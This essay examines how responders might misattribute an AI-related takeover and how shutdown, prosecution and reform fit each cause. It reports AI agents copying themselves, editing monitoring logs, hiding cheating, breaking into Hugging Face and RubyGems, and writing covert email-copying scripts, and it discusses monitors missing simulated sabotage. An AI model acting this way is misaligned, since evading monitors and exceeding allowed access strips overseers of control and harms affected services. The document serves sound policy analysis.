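# How Misattributing a Developing Takeover Would Misdirect the Crisis Response

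## The three possible causes of a takeover and what responders see

In a takeover, humanity at large or its legitimate institutions lose control over major decisions in a way that is hard to reverse. Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause one in three ways. In a misaligned AI takeover, a system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend, and gains enough resources and access that people can no longer stop it. In a human power grab, a person or small group seizes power illegitimately, using AI to do work that once required many supporters. In a structural loss of control, competition and dependence on AI move decisions out of human hands without anyone intending it. Nobody has observed a full takeover of any of these kinds.

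Responders are the governments, AI developers, infrastructure operators and courts that can act against a takeover. The cause matters to them because a response that works against one cause can fail against another. For example, switching off an AI model does little to stop a minister who has already replaced the police chiefs. Misattribution means acting on the wrong cause, whether or not anyone has stated that cause in public. An agency that quietly revokes an AI system's access when its own director is behind the takeover has misattributed it.

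### What counts as losing control

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes loss of control as a situation in which general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and getting control back is "either extremely costly or impossible". The word "anyone's" excludes the case of a dictator whose AI systems obey him perfectly, although his citizens have lost control of their government. The relevant chapter concentrates on active loss of control, where AI systems behave in ways that undermine oversight, and mostly sets aside the passive kind, where people rely on AI so heavily that their oversight stops meaning much. So "loss of control" in this sense fits misaligned AI best, though a person may still be the original cause, since Bengio and colleagues allow that someone could design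 or instruct a system to undermine control.

Other definitions use different criteria. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, defines a takeover as AI systems deciding what happens on Earth instead of humans, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). That also excludes a dictator who uses obedient AI. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), sets a lower bar, requiring only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The situation doesn't have to last, so an incident that engineers clean up within a week could meet this definition.

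Responders need the wider term because they may have to deal with any of the three causes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is hard to cover all three with one definition. The paper treats control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. A coup leader gains control as the public loses it. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, if AI disrupts the arrangements they depended on.

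### One scenario for each cause

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) describes much the same three routes as possible paths to catastrophe. He calls them AI takeover, extreme power concentration and systemic control loss.

In a hypothetical case of misaligned AI, a logistics company runs several thousand AI agents (systems that use tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision) and trains them on a score for on-time delivery. The agents learn to pursue the score, which is close to what the company wanted but not the same. Bengio and colleagues describe a small real example in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. At the logistics company, when engineers schedule a change to the scoring, some agents copy themselves to rented servers, pay through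 a supplier's account, and edit the monitoring reports that would have shown the copying. To take over, they would still have to evade oversight, carry out long plans and block countermeasures, all together and in the real world.

A human power grab needs no such malfunction. For example, a defence minister who expects to lose an election could bypass parliament and postpone the vote. If AI systems loyal to him handle surveillance, draft orders and fly part of the drone fleet, he can do without most of the officers and clerks who might have refused him or talked to a journalist. A chief executive with privileged access to a company's most capable models could attempt something similar. In both cases, the AI systems do exactly what the person in control asks, so they would pass a test of whether they follow that person's instructions.

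In the structural case, no one is plotting a takeover, and for a long time no one is obviously harmed. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, an essay giving one author's view, gives a simplified example of two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One firm has a team that studies each recommendation before acting on it. The other follows its AI blindly, makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day, and earns far more. A bank regulator, a hospital trust and a tax office could face the same choice, each with a backlog and a rival or a minister asking why it is slow. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that such pressure could irreversibly strip people of influence without any coordinated power-seeking, because those who give in to it displace those who hold out.

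The causes can also combine. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who attempts such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves, since the plotters would have to trust the AI and could hardly use other people to check it.

### How likely a takeover is, and what has happened so far

Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe it could be. They differ because they disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them.

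Existing estimates of the risk from AI don't settle much, partly because they cover different events. La Nouvelle Tribune reported that Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. He also gives roughly even odds of a takeover if developers build as fast as they can. In December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20%. These estimates are subjective and shouldn't be averaged.

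Experiments offer limited help in judging which cause is more likely. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They covered only systems from mid-2025 or earlier and left out the passive route. Responders therefore cannot use the verdict to judge whether misaligned AI is more or less likely than the other causes.

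The nearest thing to a real case came in July 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Bengio and colleagues had concluded in February that systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describes the incident as following almost the same arc as a takeover attempt. But the main steps it lacked, treating humans as obstacles to overcome and aiming for a full takeover, are large ones. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI会否失控毁灭人类？* argues, roughly in line with the evidence, that a single intrusion is still a long way from a system that can hold resources over time and keep people from intervening. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not predict severe loss of control either, but it does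 not treat that uncertainty as a sign that these systems will stay controllable.

### The same signs under each cause

Suppose an auditor at a government agency finds four things in one week. A large share of the computing bill isn't assigned to anyone. AI systems hold permissions they didn't have in the spring. Several decisions went through without the officials who normally sign them. A person or an AI system has altered two nights of logs. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, but the harder problem is telling the worrying explanations apart, because they fit the findings equally well.

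| What the auditor finds | Misaligned AI | Human power grab | Structural loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained compute use | Agents run copies of themselves, or work of their own, on machines nobody assigned to them | A faction runs a hidden project under a false budget line | Departments bought capacity separately, automated systems order more, and no one keeps the total |
| New permissions for AI systems | A system stole credentials or persuaded an administrator to grant access | A senior figure granted them to get round staff who might refuse orders | Managers approved each request because manual sign-off was too slow |
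| Officials bypassed | The system routes its work around people who would stop it | The plotters route decisions around people who would object | Human review had become the bottleneck, so the office dropped it |
| Altered logs | The system edits the records of its own actions | An insider removes the orders | Clean-up software overwrites files, and staff fill in approvals that they never really gave |

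Some of these readings have more evidence behind them than others. The misaligned AI reading now has a recorded incident to draw on. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure" to the agents, according to the Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*. The intruders were in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems only on 19 July. Bengio gave an example of altered records in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, where he said that the agents had changed their answers to hide their cheating. The structural readings draw on ordinary commercial pressure. Bengio and colleagues note that deployers may cut back on safeguards such as limited permissions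 when these are costly or slow to develop. For the power grab, Bales has no actual case to cite and argues from what AI-run surveillance and autonomous militaries would let an autocrat do.

A more recent case shows how hard it is to infer a cause from a single trace. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. An investigator who found such scripts without context would reasonably suspect a spy. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI guessed that they were a side effect of training the model to resist prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in the text a model reads, but said it was uncertain. If the developer that trained the model cannot be sure why it produced the scripts, an outside agency in the middle of a crisis will probably do worse.

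The speed of a takeover isn't a reliable guide to its cause either. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes an accumulative pattern in which threats and vulnerabilities build up for years until a trigger point, when control is lost. To someone who starts watching at the trigger, this structural failure would look like a deliberate attack. A misaligned system or a patient faction could also spend years collecting small permissions, which would look like administrative drift in the records. Uuk and colleagues warn that in the most severe cases people may be unable to detect an incident, attribute it, or recover from it.

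### Cause, legal responsibility and public blame

Responders tend to treat three questions as one: what is driving events, who is legally responsible, and whom the government should blame in public. The July incident shows how much the answers can differ. OpenAI described its models' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve a cybersecurity evaluation. That is a claim about what drove events, and it doesn't settle whether the company is liable, because a firm can be liable for something it didn't intend.

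Bengio told the Security Council that the agents' actions "would be crimes if committed by a human". But an investigator can be quite sure that an AI system, rather than a human, carried out an intrusion and still have no defendant, or have several: the developer, the company that deployed the system, and the employee who widened its access. Bengio and colleagues list liability for AI agents among the unsolved problems for policymakers, especially where many agents interact and it is hard to tell when and how the failure occurred. The structural case may be even harder to prosecute, because a court might find a dozen officials who each signed something they shouldn't have, but none who directed the takeover.

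The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI interpreted the July incident in two ways. It said the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but its graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. Both can be true. People were at fault for the security lapse, which helps explain how the agents got out, while the training explains what they did with that opportunity. A government that hears only about the lapse will improve security without changing how agents are trained.

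Whether to blame someone publicly is another separate decision. A minister may have good reason to name a culprit early, to warn other agencies or calm a market, and equally good reason to keep quiet while investigators watch a suspect. Naming a culprit adds no evidence about the cause, but it makes changing course later more embarrassing.

### Why waiting has a price

If the signs are ambiguous, responders will naturally want more evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. In a takeover, the harm from waiting grows because control becomes harder to recover the longer someone or something else has had it.

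This entrenchment takes a different form under each cause. A misaligned system that copies itself to new hardware gives responders more machines to find. A faction fills offices with appointees who have reason to protect one another, and Bales expects an initial concentration of power to intensify as those with the best access to AI gain still more. Structural loss of control entrenches through dependence on AI, and official figures can look excellent while this happens. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that grows quickly while the human share in its decisions shrinks. The pace also differs with the cause, so responders who don't know the cause can't tell how long it is safe to wait.

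An essay from MIRI, an institute whose main aim is to persuade humanity to stop before AI becomes too powerful to control, argues that dependence on AI makes unplugging it more harmful with each generation of systems. Suppose a hospital saves one hundred patients a week, and two hundred once it brings in AI. Removing the AI would then look like letting a hundred patients die every week rather than returning to normal. The essay adds that there is nothing like a ready off switch for advanced AI. It also recalls that after Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting electric power nationwide for two minutes in tribute. Critics objected to the lost output and the danger to life, and the country settled for one minute of voluntary dimming.

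The essay overstates the difficulty of a rapid large-scale response when it calls one "realistically impossible", at least for the early stages. Lianhe Zaobao reported that after the July incident, OpenAI isolated the models involved and paused part of its training. Those models were still in internal testing, and no hospital or power grid depended on them.

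## What each cause calls for: shutdown, prosecution or reform

Shutdown, prosecution and reform each work only if a particular cause is the true one. OpenAI's pause after the July incident was a sensible response to a problem inside its own systems. Responders would need police and courts to deal with a minister who postpones an election. If a tax office has stopped checking what its AI decides, there is nobody to arrest, and switching the AI off would leave a backlog and too few people to clear it, so the office would need reform.

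### Shutting down AI systems

A shutdown can be very small. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account. It blocks the credentials an agent needs. Halting a single request or agent by mistake usually does little harm, since the operator can restore the credentials and run the job again.

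Developers have procedures for larger shutdowns, and OpenAI rewrote its own after the July incident. An AI monitor now reads the models' chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes as it works, and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, so they don't have to prove that a training run is dangerous before stopping it. OpenAI wants to make shutdown fully automatic for severe cases. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but this is the company's own estimate, made when it already knew about the incident.

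Anthropic has put more work into testing whether a monitor can notice sabotage, which a 30-minute rule depends on. Axios reports that the company ran 40 specially designed simulated attacks past its monitor ten times. The monitor missed half of them in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about.

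These procedures also require that the model run on machines the company controls and that the people in charge want to stop it. Powerful systems run across many computers, so switching off one machine would not stop them. A chief executive behind the takeover would probably control the shutdown procedure too. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid authorisation, which could let someone outside the company cut off computing power. Countries would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in all cutting-edge chips, and whoever issued the authorisations would also hold a good deal of power.

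A successful shutdown stops a takeover only if AI is driving it. A misaligned system can do nothing more once engineers have found and stopped every copy, but a minister using AI to seize power would still have his appointees after losing his surveillance and drones.

The damage from a shutdown depends on who relies on the system. A shutdown is reversible in that engineers can reload a saved model later, but a machine that loses power loses whatever was in its working memory. That could include the instructions an agent received and the name of the account that sent them. An investigator would want a copy of that memory before anyone turned the machine off.

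### Who can order a shutdown

The US government has already taken two AI models offline, though indirectly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The company couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it had to take the models offline for everyone (Maldonado, *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, 2026). Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a prompting technique that gets past a model's guardrails, which would let Fable 5 find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that people could reproduce it on other models.

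War on the Rocks describes the order as the end of a 24-hour scramble, so a government can get from alarm to shutdown in about a day if the company complies. Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible and the facts murky. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarizes his wider complaint that the US has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. The order would also be a poor tool against a takeover because it covered only foreigners. It became a general shutdown only because the company couldn't check nationality. A developer with better identity checks could have kept serving Americans, including any who were planning a coup.

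The executive branch has other powers over developers. *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if Anthropic didn't accept the Pentagon's terms. The act lets the president direct private industry for national defence. By early March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk, and Lawfare expected legal challenges to the designation. Neither measure was a safety shutdown, but a leader attempting a power grab could use the same powers to make a developer hand over its models.

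No federal law has yet been written specifically for such emergencies. H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill was still in committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Two of its limits could matter in a takeover. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and the Hugging Face breach began in a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released. It also covers only systems that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, that would exclude any model in its first months on the market.

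California has a more detailed plan but, so far, no more power to carry it out. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a state report from November 2026 recommends letting officials halt a model if they have strong evidence that it is about to cause a catastrophe or that people are in serious danger of losing control of it. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state would step in only if a company failed or refused to act, and developers would work with their cloud providers to prepare containment steps such as stopping training and disabling agents, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The report acknowledges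 that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

The European Union's AI Act already contains a power of this kind. Article 93 allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply. But withdrawing a model from the market is no help in finding stolen copies of it. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the EU's Code of Practice adds deadlines of two days for reporting serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The Code is voluntary, but providers can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

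China's rules for public-facing generative AI require many providers to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Article 21 lets regulators suspend a service in serious cases. Official guidance sorts AI incidents into four severity levels and sets out a response for each phase, from prevention to recovery. But Zhang and colleagues judge that China's rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. Seventeen Chinese companies have also voluntarily committed to safety testing and timely fixes.

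OpenAI and Anthropic also largely choose their own procedures, though California's SB 53 has since January 2026 required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) wrote in October that it was still dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified, and little had changed by the end of November.

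### Extreme options against a worldwide AI

If a misaligned system had already spread around the world, responders might consider much more drastic steps. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, looked at three that the US could conceivably take alone and at short notice. He assumed officials had already established that a rogue AI posed an imminent catastrophic threat, so attribution was not part of the problem.

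The first option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude. The resulting electromagnetic pulse induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. At its peak of about 50,000 volts per metre, it would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna. But a single detonation produces a strong field (over 75% of the peak) across only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Buildings also weaken the pulse. Metal siding without windows cuts the field inside to a tenth, and large data centres may have similar protection, but nobody can know the real effect without trying it.

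The pulse could also wreck the power grids that people would need to keep fighting the AI. Other nuclear states might mistake the launched warheads for a first strike and respond with their own.

The second option is to shut down the internet. One way is to attack the domain name system, which translates names such as web addresses into the numbers that computers use. It depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them headquartered in the US. If all 13 went down, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, once stored copies expired. However, a capable AI could use the numbers directly. Another way is to make the largest network providers withdraw the routes that direct traffic, but many of those providers are outside the US, and an AI might set up its own routes.

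Responders could also cut physical connections. There are more than 1,000 internet exchange points and 600 active or planned submarine cables, far too many to disconnect in time. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. Any of these methods would at best contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise that work without the internet.

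Vermeer's third option is to release other software against the rogue AI. One version would copy itself widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, while another would find the rogue AI and delete it. The second kind could run on entire data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal capacity. But it might need so much independence to succeed that people couldn't control it either. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options, but calls them highly speculative.

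He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that countries need to plan together before a crisis. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, so his paper doesn't show that shutdown fails in general. It does show how much harm large-scale measures could do if the diagnosis were wrong. If the real culprit were a general with obedient AI systems, an internet shutdown would silence the people trying to organise against him.

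### Acting against people

Measures against people, such as arrest, removal from office and asset freezes, make sense only if identifiable people are directing the takeover and it will falter without them. These measures also require police, judges and legislators who will still act against those people.

The standard of proof differs with each measure. In the US, police need probable cause to arrest someone, roughly a reasonable basis for believing that the person committed a crime. A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which can take years to gather in a complicated case. Police can therefore arrest a plotter quickly on partial evidence, but prosecutors need fuller evidence to keep him in prison.

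Removing a president from power depends mostly on votes. The House of Representatives can impeach a president by a simple majority, and conviction needs two thirds of the Senate, but the Constitution sets no standard of proof. Under the 25th Amendment, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can transfer the president's powers immediately by declaring him unable to do the job. If he disputes this, Congress generally has 21 days to decide, and two thirds of both houses must vote to stop him from resuming his powers. Neither route helps much if the cabinet and a third of the Senate support the plotter.

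Removing a leader can take months even when institutions hold, as it did in South Korea. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. The National Assembly voted to end it within hours, and the immediate danger passed overnight. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December. Investigators arrested him on 15 January, after his security service had blocked a first attempt, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office on 4 April, four months after the declaration. Yoon had no AI systems that could replace soldiers who were reluctant to carry out his orders.

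A company can move faster than the courts. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 without having to prove anything. He was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. A board that removed a chief executive over a suspected power grab could face the same revolt, especially if it couldn't show its evidence.

Freezing money requires less proof than convicting someone. American prosecutors can ask a court to freeze suspected criminal assets on probable cause. The Treasury can impose sanctions if it has reason to believe that someone meets the criteria. But the main US sanctions law applies to threats that come wholly or largely from abroad, so it is poorly suited to a domestic plot. All member states must agree to EU sanctions, and EU courts expect a sufficiently solid factual basis for them.

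Governments can usually lift a freeze, but its effects may last. Lawfare cites MBaer, a Swiss bank that was appealing against an order revoking its licence when a proposed US measure threatened its access to dollars. The next day it dropped the appeal and went into liquidation, and the US never finalised the measure. A company that runs data centres could collapse in the same way before any court had examined the evidence against it.

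Arrests can do similar harm. A court can release an engineer after a week in custody, but if the real cause is a misaligned system, responders may have most needed the engineer's understanding of that system during that week.

### Reforming how institutions use AI

Reform is the remedy for structural loss of control. It changes the conditions that lead institutions to hand decisions to AI, through market rules, limits on delegation, liability and efforts to rebuild human capacity. For example, a financial regulator could require a person to review every trade above a certain size. Firms that study their AI's recommendations would no longer lose out to firms that follow them blindly, at least until trading moved to a country without the rule.

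California's recommendations include measures of this sort for AI developers. The state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). It could also limit what developers may delegate by capping recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. The state's expert advisers also suggested that officials, instead of AI companies, could choose each model's auditor. A METR employee had told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports.

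Liability makes carelessness expensive. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it liable for cyberattacks by its agents. If he wins, other companies will have a financial reason to supervise their agents more closely. Such a case needs less proof than a criminal prosecution, since civil claimants generally have to show only that their account is more likely true than not. But the lawsuit could take years to resolve.

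New laws also take a long time, even when politicians are in a hurry. California's governor ordered AI safety recommendations in September 2026 and published them in November. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly after taking office in January. Bills would then need votes and detailed rules, and companies would need time to comply. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect only in January 2027. The United States still has no single comprehensive federal AI law, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Congress is arguing over whether federal rules should displace state ones. A year from proposal to binding rule is optimistic,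 and several years wouldn't be surprising.

Human capacity can take longer to restore. Suppose a hospital trust stops training radiologists because AI reads its scans. In the US, a radiologist trains for about five years after medical school and needs experienced colleagues to learn from. The trust could require tomorrow that a person check every scan, but it wouldn't have the radiologists to do it. It would have to keep using the AI for several years while it trained them.

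Reform does less sudden damage than an internet shutdown, and a legislature can usually amend or repeal a bad rule. But reform still slows services, makes companies pay for compliance, and drives some of them elsewhere. It also depends on having enough time and on nobody actively resisting. A misaligned system can copy itself long before a committee meets, and a minister attempting a coup might sponsor a reform that gave his office new emergency powers over AI.

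### How officials chose when they didn't know the culprit

RAND has run an exercise in which participants had to choose a response before they knew who was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the scenario, called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. Participants played members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. The 50 participants across the four runs were seven current or former government principals, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and other organisations.

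Each run lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first, participants learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were under way elsewhere, and no one could tell them who was behind the Los Angeles attack. They discussed the likely culprit and what to recommend to the president. In the second turn, set a week later, they received confirmation that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide, even taking control of factories. Participants then had to say what they would do next and review their earlier advice.

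Participants' preferred responses depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. These responses are incompatible, since a government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help with network security.

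Participants said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive. In every run, they doubted that the US could carry out a wide-scale shutdown of the affected machines, many of which might come from foreign manufacturers. They thought some steps were worth taking whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

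The exercise is good evidence that experienced people want conflicting responses depending on the culprit. It is much weaker evidence about which response would work, because note-takers recorded the discussions but nothing tested the outcomes. Smith and colleagues also chose to focus on loss of control and made small changes to the scenario between runs. The main possibilities were a foreign state, terrorists and a rogue AI. They did not include a domestic faction seizing power or a structural failure with no culprit.

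### Where the remedies conflict

The remedies for the three causes of a takeover can also conflict, although here the argument rests on how the remedies work, not on an exercise. Shutting down an agent immediately may destroy evidence that a prosecutor needs, but waiting another week to watch a suspect may leave a dangerous system running. Reformers need officials to admit how little they checked, and officials who fear arrest will probably keep quiet.

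| True cause | Shutting down AI systems | Acting against people | Reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | The main remedy, if responders can reach every copy | Does little to stop the AI. Conflict with shutdown: arrests can remove the engineers who know how to contain it | Too slow to contain the AI, but necessary afterwards to change how developers train and test agents |
| Human power grab | Takes away some of the plotters' tools, but leaves their appointees in place. Conflict with prosecution: cutting power can destroy records of who gave the orders | The main remedy, while police, courts and legislators can still act independently | Too slow to stop the plotters. Conflict with prosecution: new emergency powers may go to the suspects |
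| Structural loss of control | Interrupts services people depend on. Conflict with reform: the harm can turn the public against any limit on AI | There may be no one who directed it. Conflict with reform: fear of prosecution discourages officials from admitting what went wrong | The main remedy, but it takes years |

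## How responders in 2026 handled AI agent attacks without knowing the source

Responders to two real attacks by OpenAI's agents in 2026 had to act without knowing who was behind the damage, much like the participants in RAND's exercise. In May, agents flooded RubyGems, the public registry for packages of Ruby code. In July, agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents also got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the Australian government received a report only in September.

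None of the incidents was a takeover. The agents gained no lasting control over anyone, and OpenAI confirmed its part once the evidence pointed to the company, which someone planning a coup would not do. Responders also didn't have to worry that their own superiors were behind the attacks. So the incidents are evidence only about how people defend a system when they don't know whose agents are attacking it.

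### The RubyGems attack, from May to September

An OpenAI agent uploaded its first package to RubyGems on 5 May, according to *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026), an analysis from the AI safety group Nightingale Collective. On 11 May, a monitoring system run by the software security company Mend.io raised the first alarm, flagging more than 120 suspicious packages. Maciej Mensfeld, a Mend.io employee who is also on the RubyGems security team, removed them, then prepared a fix for the weakness that let one actor open many accounts. Before the fix went live, the attacker had opened thousands more accounts, according to Mend.io's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*.

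On 12 May the maintainers closed RubyGems to new registrations. They called the problem a "DDoS attack" (an attempt to overwhelm a service with traffic) and "spam activity", according to SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations*. Mensfeld called it a major malicious attack, and The Hacker News reported that nobody knew who was responsible. By 13 May the flood had stopped and the maintainers had removed more than 500 packages. They reopened registrations on 16 May.

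Responders also disagreed about how big the attack was. Kitts and colleagues count over 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May. Mend.io wrote of tens of thousands, while Socket, which looks for malicious code in package registries, was tracking 155 packages and versions when it named the campaign GemStuffer on 13 May.

After registrations reopened, the agents published five more packages on 26 and 27 May and another 83 on 18 June. No one publicly connected any of this with OpenAI until 11 September, when the Nightingale Collective published its analysis. In a statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems to get online "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". This happened during a training run, according to La Opinión's *OpenAI suma otro incidente de seguridad tras el ataque de sus agentes* (2026).

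The Nightingale Collective understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them about its role in the attack. Willison's (2026) blog post on the findings, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, suggests that either OpenAI couldn't find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face breach, or it knew and kept quiet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, two unnamed people told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realised their AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective found it. If they are right, OpenAI, like the maintainers, didn't know the source of the attack before then.

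On the day of the attribution, Ruby Central, the organisation behind RubyGems, published an update whose title still referred to the "spam-publishing campaign", according to the references in Gridinsoft's *RubyGems May Attack*.

### How Socket read the code

The best public analysis from the week of the attack is Edwards's (2026) *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government*, written for Socket. He found that the packages collected pages from the websites of three London councils, Lambeth, Wandsworth and Southwark, and republished them inside new packages. The pages were mostly committee calendars and agendas that anyone could read, so it was unclear why anyone would go to such trouble to get them.

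Edwards suggested that the campaign could be registry spam, a trial version of a worm (a program that spreads by itself), an automated scraper using RubyGems for storage, or a deliberate test of how to abuse a registry. The scraper explanation came close, because the agents were gathering public information and using the registry to move and store it. But a scraper is normally a script that somebody wrote for the purpose, and none of the four explanations involved AI agents improvising during a developer's training run.

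He also inferred several things about the author from the code. He took its handling of awkward characters as a sign of "confident, experienced Ruby authorship". The code met a strict requirement of the RubyGems software, which suggested to him that the author had tested the technique in practice. It also used three separate access keys, which he interpreted as deliberate compartmentalisation to keep the campaign going if RubyGems revoked one.

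These were reasonable observations, but they don't distinguish a skilled person from a language model. A model trained on experienced programmers' code can write code that looks like theirs. The separate keys also have a simpler explanation, which is that many agents were working on their own tasks and each needed an account. This explanation is probably right, but OpenAI hasn't published the agents' reasoning for this case. Mend.io similarly wrote "Someone planned this" because so many packages contacted British government sites. Agents with similar assignments would produce the same pattern without a plan.

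Edwards did record details that didn't fit a professional criminal well. The code was repetitive and noisy, hardly anyone downloaded the packages, and some of the files had names like "evil" and "hack". Willison later pointed to a comment in which an agent had labelled its own code a malicious crawler. The significance of these details is easy to see in hindsight, but in May Edwards had about two days of evidence, and OpenAI hadn't yet confirmed any comparable incident.

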